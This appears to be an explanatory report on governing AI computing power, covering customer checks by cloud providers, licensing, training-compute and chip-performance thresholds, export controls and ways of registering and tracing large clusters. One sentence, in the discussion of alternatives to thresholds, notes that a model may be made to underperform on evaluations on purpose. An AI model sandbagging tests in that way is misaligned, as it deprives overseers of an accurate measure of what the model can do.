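# Regulating access to AI computing power: customer checks by cloud providers and government approval of large training clusters

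## What is proposed, and why computing power

Companies train the most capable AI models on very large groups of specialised chips, so one proposed way to regulate the models is to control who may build or rent the chips. Researchers, companies and governments have put forward several versions of this idea since 2023. Some would only require companies to report large groups of chips or large training runs to the government. Others would require cloud companies to identify their customers, or would forbid anyone to build or train above a certain size without a government licence. The United States has required licences for some remote use of AI chips since November 2026. The computing power used to train or run an AI model is commonly called compute.

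### What a large training run needs

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run uses data to set those numbers. Chips run a batch of examples through the model, calculate how far its output was off, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat the process with further batches for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

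Researchers measure a training run by its total operations, an operation (FLOP for short) being one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. They measure a chip, or a cluster of chips, by operations per second. Multiplication gets you from one to the other:

operations in a run = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of the peak reached × seconds

The fraction depends heavily on the links between the chips. Chips that train one model together exchange results constantly, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data from another. Sastry, Heim and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers usually keep a cluster inside one large data centre for this reason. Their example of an AI supercomputer was an Amazon machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which drew a little over 25 megawatts, not counting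 cooling and networking.

That is now small compared with a site in Indiana, which has reached 1,037 megawatts at a cost of $39.3 billion. These figures come from the October 2026 version of *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a running profile by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Amazon owns the chips and the AI developer Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips could together perform as many operations per second as 818,000 H100s. The site has more chips than that because it uses Amazon's own design, which is less powerful than the H100. In October 2025, when the estimate was 300,000 H100-equivalents, the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Amazon chips were running there. At that ratio, the site now holds well over a million. It ranks first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers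 ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which notes for comparison that the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

Suppose a developer used a tenth of New Carlisle for one 90-day training run and kept the chips at 40% of their peak speed. The whole site peaks at 1.62 × 10^21 low-precision operations per second, the kind chips do fastest, so the run would total about 5 × 10^26 operations.

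These figures are estimates. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and says its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It counts New Carlisle's two newest buildings as operational based on a rule of thumb for how long a building takes to start operating after its roof is on. The figures also go out of date quickly, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

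A site is also not the same as a training cluster. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. New Carlisle is part of a larger Amazon project that, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025), spans three states and uses most of its chips for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. An official who knows the size of a building therefore knows roughly the largest model someone could train in it, but not much about what anyone is training.

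### Who owns the clusters

According to Epoch AI, five American companies known in the industry as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter. All but Meta run large cloud businesses and so are compute providers, meaning companies that rent out AI chips over a network.

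Specialist providers come below them. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active capacity, and Epoch AI counts dozens of others. National laboratories run large clusters, but the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The "sovereign AI" projects that non-American governments sponsor made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of them.

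The developers of the leading models are a different list from the owners of the chips.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, its parent |
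| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX, its parent |

The estimates are Epoch AI's, and some are rough. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The right-hand column matters for regulation because a duty on cloud companies to check their customers reaches OpenAI and Anthropic through the firms they rent from. Google DeepMind does not rent, so a rule that covers it has to treat use inside a company as a rental. These arrangements also change. SpaceX built its data centres for its own models but now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

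These five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little under a third of the world's stock. The stock must be near 20 million, because Google's 5 million is about a quarter of it. Much of the computing power these developers don't use goes to advertising and recommendation systems, ordinary cloud customers and smaller AI companies.

AI compute is just as concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies' share is lower, at just over 5%, in Epoch AI's ownership figures, which exclude smuggled chips and any computing power those companies rent abroad.

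### Reporting, checking customers and licensing

Public debate often lumps together three different rules as "regulating compute". They put the duty on different people, and only one requires anyone to get the government's permission before going ahead.

A reporting rule requires the owner of a cluster or the developer of a model to notify the authority that it exists, but not to wait for approval. Academics had been suggesting for some years that compute could be governed (Sastry and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang as among the first), but the best-known reporting rule was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters and to notify the government before a very large training run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

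A customer check requires the compute provider to establish who is renting its chips, who owns that customer and what the service is for. Banks have long had to do the same to catch money laundering, and the name "know-your-customer" (KYC) comes from banking. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a version of it in 2023. Later that year, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out a full proposal for the US government. Providers would keep records on customers above a set amount of compute, report those matching a government profile of high risk, and cut off customers the government names, while all others would rent as before.

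Under a licensing system, nobody may build the cluster or start the training run until the authority approves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the idea its first large audience on 16 May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability. Nine days later, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed licences for the data centres as well. The Washington Examiner's *Microsoft president lays out proposal for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2023) described the plan as one of a series of such calls from the industry. In the academic version that followed, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), cloud companies would enforce the rules by refusing compute to any developer that lacked a required licence. Legislators have since written licensing into bills.

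The rules can be combined, and a licence probably needs the other two, since an authority can't refuse a run it doesn't know about or a customer who has given a false name. But someone can support one rule without supporting the next. Egan and Heim wanted customer checks, but in the same paper they advised against a blanket ban on Chinese companies' use of American clouds because they thought it would take business from American providers and push China to build its own. Sastry and colleagues reviewed a dozen possible measures, up to a scheme requiring several parties to consent before a risky run can start, and noted that they disagreed among themselves about which, if any, were desirable.

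### Why compute rather than data or algorithms

The fullest statement of the case is still the paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities. The paper starts from the claim that a model's abilities depend heavily on compute. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, growing 350 million times in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or so over the same period, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They bought more because training with more compute produced better models. Under the "scaling laws" that researchers have found, each doubling of compute lowers a model's prediction error by roughly the same proportion. These laws are less good at predicting when a particular skill will appear, which limits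 how much a regulator can infer about a model's danger from its training compute alone.

Proponents argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, for four reasons. It can be detected, because tens of thousands of chips need a large building, a power supply and cooling. It can be withheld, because whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user, and two users can't have the same chip at the same moment. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute can be counted in chips and in operations per second, while nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. Compute also has few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

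The proposals concentrate on training because it is the last stage at which the activity is big enough for a regulator to see. An authority could instead regulate what people do with finished models, as it does with most products. Sastry and colleagues object that a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips to run, and that once thieves steal a model or its developer publishes it, no regulator could find all the copies. They concede that focusing on training leaves out specialised models that are dangerous without being large.

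Two of the four grounds look strong. Counting chips is routine, and a developer that can't get chips from one source will struggle to find them elsewhere. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the whole industry and that new factories take years to build. Supply at the design stage is somewhat less concentrated than in 2024, when the paper gave Nvidia over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of processor most AI work uses. Nvidia's chips now make up just over 60% of all AI compute on Epoch AI's broader measure, which includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

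Withholding has worked less consistently. The United States has barred exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), perhaps a third of China's total compute. This counts more against controls on selling chips than against controls on renting them because, as Egan and Heim point out, a provider can end a rental at any moment, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

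Detection is the most contested of the four claims, and Sastry and colleagues make much of the case against it themselves. Very large sites can be detected, as outsiders showed by using satellite pictures and planning documents to follow construction at New Carlisle building by building. Epoch AI says sites become harder to find below about 100 megawatts, which is several times what the 20,000-chip Amazon machine drew. A builder willing to pay more might also hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, although in early 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Spreading training over many smaller sites would weaken the claim further. Even when a site is known, a cluster training a new model looks from outside much like one serving an old model to customers, and telling them apart takes the owner's cooperation. The claim is therefore well supported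 for large sites but much less so for training runs, which most of the proposed rules are meant to control.

### What would make a rule workable

A rule of any of these strengths works only if the authority can find out the facts it depends on, such as the size of a cluster, the real owner of a customer or the purpose of a job. The authority also has to be able to act in time. If a report on a 90-day run like the one above arrives in the fourth month, the model is already finished and its owner can copy it. The rule has to catch nearly all large runs, including those by people trying to evade it. It should also burden few other users, which is difficult because users other than the five leading developers hold more than two thirds of AI compute. These last two requirements conflict, since a lower size limit catches more evaders but also more university groups and ordinary companies.

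## Deciding which clusters and training runs are covered

A size limit needs a quantity to measure and a threshold. Regulators care about how dangerous a finished model will be, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, so rules on compute use a proxy that can be measured earlier.

### What an authority could measure

The total number of operations in a training run is the proxy most closely tied to the model itself. A developer can calculate it in advance, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data (a token is a word or part of one). A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this measure in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They add that companies plan such runs carefully because they are expensive, and that a compute provider can check the total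 against its own records without seeing the model or the data.

Models trained with the same total compute can differ greatly, though. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives the example of two models with equal totals, only one of which has had safety training. She also lists cases where lawmakers haven't specified what counts toward the total. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and it is unclear whether the training of every expert counts. The same problem arises when a company combines several small models in one product, or when one developer releases a model that another trains further.

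Heim and Koessler accept that there is no standard way to count operations, but they think the details matter little while the largest runs grow fourfold a year. At that rate, a 50% overcount equals only three and a half months of growth. This answers the disputes about arithmetic, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the operations when a model passes from one company to another, a question that can affect nearly the whole total.

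Operations per second measure the speed of a cluster rather than the size of a training run. The buyer and seller know the figure when the chips are ordered, so an authority can act on it long before training starts. But the figure is the same whether the cluster is used to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

US export controls use a variant called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces those controls, multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Many chips do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the product is usually about the same for both. When the products differ, BIS uses the highest. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their TPPs.

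Manufacturers publish the speeds, so anyone with a list of the chips can do the calculation. But TPP leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as its H100 but faster memory, which makes it better at running trained models. When BIS relaxed its policy on some chip exports to China in January 2026, it limited memory speed as well as setting a ceiling of 21,000 TPP.

Power draw is the easiest quantity for outsiders to learn. The electricity company knows it, and a large site has to arrange its supply before it opens. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centres will have to disclose their power use and chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But a limit in megawatts allows more computing with each more efficient generation of chips. It also works badly for small clusters. At the same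 power per chip as the 20,000-chip Amazon machine, 760 H100s draw just under a megawatt, which is less than many factories do.

Spending is harder to check from outside. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming an optimistic $1.80 an hour for an H100. With 16-bit operations at 40% of peak speed, the run would cost about $125 million at the same hourly price, so even an honest estimate depends on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. A company that owns its chips pays no rent, so someone has to decide what renting them would have cost. As chips get cheaper, a fixed spending limit would also allow runs about twice as large every two years.

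Revenue is a simpler test because the figure is already in a company's accounts before training begins. The heavier duties in California's AI safety law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects small firms, but the test applies to companies rather than models. A new laboratory with billions from investors but no product yet would stay under the limit even while training a leading model.

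### The thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used total operations to decide what is covered. The exception is the November 2026 rule, which controls access to chips for every use except product and content recommendation systems.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations in training | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
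| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Publication of safety information, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety and incident-reporting duties | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US rule on remote access to chips | 12,000,000 aggregate TPP provided to companies based in China and certain other countries | Licence | In force since 19 November 2026 as an interim rule |
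| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 operations | Licence to export the parameters of an unpublished model | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |

The AI Diffusion Framework controlled model parameters and required licences for chip exports worldwide (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). Its replacement removed the control on model parameters (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). BIS could still change the 12,000,000 figure, since it is taking comments until 19 January 2027 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

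The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on a large scale. Its developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

Hooker complains that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than some other number. Heim and Koessler offer a reason after the fact. In mid-2024 the largest known models fell between the two thresholds, so the EU was regulating models at the frontier, where there were already warning signs of dangerous abilities, and the United States was preparing for the next generation. By April 2025 about 30 public models had passed 10^25 operations and two had passed 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in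 Frontier AI Model Count*), so the thresholds no longer mark the frontier and the generation after it.

### From chips to training runs

An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A total TPP of 12,000,000 therefore takes about 760 chips, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA repeats from TechCrunch. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s together do about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

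With newer chips, it takes fewer to reach the limit, but the time stays the same. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, does about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. A cluster of B200s therefore reaches the limit at 333 chips, which together are as fast as the 760 H100s.

The precision of the numbers does change the time. A group of chips exactly at the limit, again at 40% of its peak, would take this long:

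| Length of the numbers | Peak operations per second at 12,000,000 TPP | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 7.5 × 10^17 | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 8 bits | 1.5 × 10^18 | 193 days | 5.3 years |
| 4 bits | 3 × 10^18 | 96 days | 2.6 years |

The H100 can't do 4-bit operations at the speed in the last row, but the B200 can. Developers already train large models partly in 8 bits, while 4-bit training is newer and less proven. The thresholds in the EU and the American states count all operations equally, whatever their bit length. Using shorter numbers therefore doesn't change the total for a given model and dataset, but it lets the same cluster reach that total sooner. The 90-day run on a tenth of New Carlisle comes to 5 × 10^26 operations if the chips work in 8 bits throughout, and half that in 16 bits. An authority that estimates a run's size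 from the cluster and the length of the run can be wrong by a factor of two or four just by assuming the wrong bit length.

The November 2026 limit converts to less than a thousandth of New Carlisle. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low, since the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much as a small order, without a licence. President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold for clusters more than a hundred times higher, at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak performs 10^26 operations, the order's other threshold, in about a month, so the two thresholds roughly matched. Nobody could train a leading model of 2026 on 760 H100s. The American limit restricts how much computing certain foreign companies can rent, but exceeding it is little evidence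 that they are training anything large.

Lawyers also give different accounts of whose compute is added together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to track compute for each group of related customers. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at one data centre or several linked ones. If that means adding unrelated companies together, two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would cross the threshold. A customer could also split its rentals among unlinked data centres, which a threshold alone can't prevent.

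### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, but estimates of how fast they do so vary widely. Among the few studies that Heim and Koessler cite, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the operations needed for a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the halving time for language models was 8 months, or 2.8 times a year, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every 5 months would be a gain of 5.3 times a year. Both estimates predate models that reason at length before answering, so current gains could lie outside this range.

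A threefold improvement per year is therefore near the middle of the evidence for language models, and a sixfold improvement is slightly beyond the fast end. Suppose a legislature set a threshold of 10^25 operations because it was worried about models trained with that much computation. After three years at the slower rate, a developer could match such a model with 3.7 × 10^23 operations. At the faster rate, it would need 4.6 × 10^22. The computation needed would fall to a tenth of the threshold after 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster rate.

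The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is also about three years old, since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. With the methods of 2023, 760 H100s would have needed a year to train a model of that size. At these rates of progress, the same chips could now train an equally capable model in two weeks at the slower rate, or in under two days at the faster one. So even a very low limit on rented chips doesn't stop a customer from training a model as capable as those of three years ago.

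These calculations treat efficiency as a single number, but a new method may help greatly with mathematics and hardly at all with biology. Owners of large clusters can use new methods too, so better efficiency does not mean that small clusters catch up with large ones. As methods improve, a fixed threshold stops corresponding to the same level of ability, but the models trained with the most compute probably remain among the most capable.

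Hooker argues that even this link is weakening, citing a public ranking of freely available models. The best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years, and many larger models now do worse than the best small ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon, which has 180 billion. But the number of operations used in training depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as many operations, despite having 22 times as many parameters. Part of the trend Hooker describes is therefore a move towards training smaller models for longer, which a threshold set in operations takes into account. The rest is a real weakening of the link, caused by better data and methods.

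**Reinforcement learning after pre-training.** Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training) and then improve it in later stages. One of these is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training operations, because later stages usually took around 1% as many, and at most 14% in the large models they knew of.

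That advice is out of date. In July 2025 xAI described the reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as being at the scale of pre-training. If the two stages use equal amounts of computing power, leaving one out halves the total. That error is smaller than the one a year of efficiency gains produces, but a developer can enlarge it on purpose by moving work from the stage that counts to the one that doesn't. California closes this gap by counting both stages. A recital in the EU Act also suggests counting all computing power used to improve the model before release.

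Training thresholds do not count the compute used at inference, when a finished model is run. A developer or user can get better answers by letting the model work longer, or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make training thresholds ineffective, since a model below the threshold might perform like one above it. The essay reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a puzzle-based test, showing that results kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

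According to the same essay, older models stop improving with extra inference compute after a while, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its normal amount might waste most of it. Counting inference toward the threshold would also be difficult, because whether a model was covered would depend on how each customer used it. One possible fix discussed in the essay is a second, smaller training threshold alongside 10^26.

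Limits on clusters don't have this problem, since a chip counts towards TPP whether it trains or runs a model. The more a model's ability depends on compute at inference, the stronger the case for regulating cluster capacity instead of training runs. The drawback is that such a rule also covers companies that only run finished models.

In distillation, a developer has a large model write examples and trains a smaller one on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to obtain comparable abilities with much less compute, possibly below the threshold. The EU recital counts the operations used to write the examples but doesn't mention those used to train the large model. Training the large model may have taken a hundred times the small model's own total.

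If a company distils its own large model, the authority already knows about that model and can ask about any others distilled from it. Distillation is harder to detect when an outsider buys millions of answers from someone else's model. No threshold on the outsider's compute would reveal where its model's ability came from, so the developer of the large model would have to notice what its customer was doing.

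### A first filter, or the whole decision

Hooker concludes from this evidence that thresholds in their current form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her example of a badly placed threshold is the executive order's separate limit for biology, 10^23 operations. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the limit by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, and would then face only the general limit, which is a thousand times higher. Hooker would replace the single number with an index of several measures.

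Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a poor guide to danger. They call it "only a very crude proxy" because abilities follow compute only loosely and risk follows abilities only loosely. They argue that the threshold should decide only which models deserve a closer look. A developer above the threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the results would determine what precautions it must take. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also describes a threshold as an imprecise way to pre-select models.

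Supporters of compute thresholds argue mainly that the alternatives are weak. Nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is done, and a developer can choose favorable tests or have the model underperform on purpose. Some researchers prefer "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations in a training run to account for better methods, but they haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use for the adjustment. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a threshold, start-ups would have to test models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, whereas a slowly rising threshold leaves that duty to a handful of large companies.

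Both sides cite the same estimate, that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Hooker takes this as evidence that training totals miss much of the risk. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a margin of safety. They expected such improvements to be incremental and unlikely to make up for several generations of larger training runs. A tenfold margin looks less safe now than it did when they last revised their paper in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first model that reasons at length before answering.

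For reporting and testing rules, I̶n̶ ̶s̶h̶o̶r̶t̶ the filter argument holds up well.

When a threshold is only a first filter, setting it badly means some companies face an unnecessary evaluation, though the EU lets them argue for an exemption. But if a company needs a licence before training, there is no model to test yet, so the threshold alone determines who must wait for permission.

Heim and Koessler partly anticipate this. They say that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, and they accept compute as the deciding measure when the rules affect only a few well-resourced companies. A licence requirement for training runs well above 10^26 operations might meet that condition. The American limit of 760 H100s would not meet it if the limit applied to everyone. That limit is defensible only because BIS applies it to customers from particular countries.

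### Moving the threshold

Hardly anyone defends a permanently fixed threshold, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) recommends that every threshold come with a mechanism for updating it.

Better training methods are a reason to lower the compute threshold, since a given ability takes fewer operations to reach each year. But a lower threshold also covers more companies, many of them small, and cheaper chips are already bringing more developers over the existing one. Experience may justify raising the threshold if models that once seemed worrying turn out to be harmless, or if society learns to defend itself against them.

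Keeping a compute threshold fixed means regulating many more models over time. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that developers would divide it among large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold. Their median projection for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 operations (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Their data leave out many less prominent models, which biases the medians downwards, but not every model they count would fall under EU or US law.

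A threshold tied to the largest training run so far would keep regulators' workload steady. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in that run, Kumar and Manning expect it to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. Hooker proposes a similar threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker worked, is based on her essay and also recommends thresholds that change over time.

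A moving threshold keeps the workload steady but reduces safety. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, the most capable model below the threshold gains the equivalent of twelve times more compute every year. A model that needed testing one year would be exempt the next, even though it was just as dangerous. A company also couldn't tell whether its planned run was covered without knowing the size of its competitors' runs, which developers often keep secret.

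A compute threshold that moves with the largest models suits an authority watching for new abilities, because these should appear first in those models. An authority worried about a known ability, such as help with making a weapon, needs a threshold that falls as methods improve. Eventually the threshold will be so low that thousands of ordinary users exceed it, and compute will no longer be a practical basis for regulation, however the threshold is calculated.

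For a licence, a published numerical threshold that an agency must review often seems the least bad choice, since a developer can know before it starts whether it needs permission. If methods improve sixfold a year, a threshold reviewed annually can be out by a factor of six, while a review every two months would keep the error to about 35%. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, but in California an agency can only recommend a change, and the legislature has to pass it.

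## Finding and registering the clusters

An authority that limits clusters needs a register of each one's location, owner and size. Owners would supply most of the entries. Finding clusters that their owners don't report is harder, and requires evidence from chip makers, planning offices, electricity companies, satellites and people who have worked at the sites.

### Asking the owners

The first American attempt to make companies report large clusters was Executive Order 14110. President Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The order provisionally defined a large cluster as machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that peak takes about 50,000 H100 chips in 8-bit operations or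 100,000 in 16-bit operations, and the order didn't say which to count.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have declared any cluster or training run above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then answered BIS's questions about them. The rule would also have raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. BIS expected it to affect no more than 15 companies and estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year in total. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and it hasn't issued one since.

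That is a very low cost for companies that spend billions on a single site, and six months' notice would have given officials time to act before a run began. But the system depended on honest answers and covered only American companies, and it ended before anyone could learn how complete the reports would be.

Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their power use and chip imports so that it can show Washington that restricted chips aren't passing through the country to China. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the plan on 12 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds that he also wants to know who operates the data centres and where they are, and that 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects have opened. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes the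 law only as under consideration, and the Digital Ministry expects to put a bill to parliament in 2027.

The government has little information about who uses Malaysia's data centres. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't make data centres name their users. It also reports that people in the industry estimate about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Johari later told a Malaysian newspaper that his ministry had no details yet about customers based in China, and that the duty to declare would cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Owners of other chips would not have to declare even a large cluster.

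Asking for both chips and power is sensible because each figure partly checks the other. The Amazon machine described earlier uses about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, so 10,000 imported H100s should draw about 13 megawatts when busy. If the site's meter never passes 5 megawatts, either most of the chips are idle or some are elsewhere. But power use alone can't establish the number of chips, as Tom's Hardware (cited by The Vanguard USA) argued. Tom's Hardware also pointed out that Johari hadn't said whether owners must give models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites.

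### Following the chips from the factory

Sales records are the best check on what cluster owners declare, because so few companies make the parts. TSMC dominates the packaging of advanced AI chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes into them. An authority with access to those companies' sales records could count every new chip, and only a handful of firms would have to do the paperwork. Their customers would object, since orders reveal business plans.

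Outsiders have already traced most of the world's AI chips to their owners without such access. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce international limits on AI, starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. This limit is loose, since a million H100s would be a bigger cluster than New Carlisle and nobody suggests that the missing chips are all in one place.

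A sales record identifies the buyer of the chips but does not always show which building they are in. The buyer may resell them or install them in rented space, where the building's operator supplies power and cooling but may know little about who uses the machines.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They expect hidden sites to be hard to detect, while the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. The simplest version needs no new technology. Inspectors visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Seven of the eight enforcement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. If officials registered every new chip from the factory onwards, they would only have to search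 for the chips sold before the system began, but that is still a large number, with about 20 million already in existence.

### Permits and grid connections

Building permits are available early in a project and cost an authority almost nothing to read. In the United States the most useful is often the air quality permit, which a data centre normally needs because its backup generators burn diesel. The application lists the generators and their capacity. Owners often install enough to power the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation finds and measures AI data centres. Applications can also include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name.

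The name on a planned data centre may not show who is building it. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by a company that sells data on such projects, reports that there is no public list of planned American data centres and that developers stay behind holding companies for as long as they can. Meta, for example, used one called Wildcat LLC. Local governments differ in what they publish, and outside the United States there may be nothing online.

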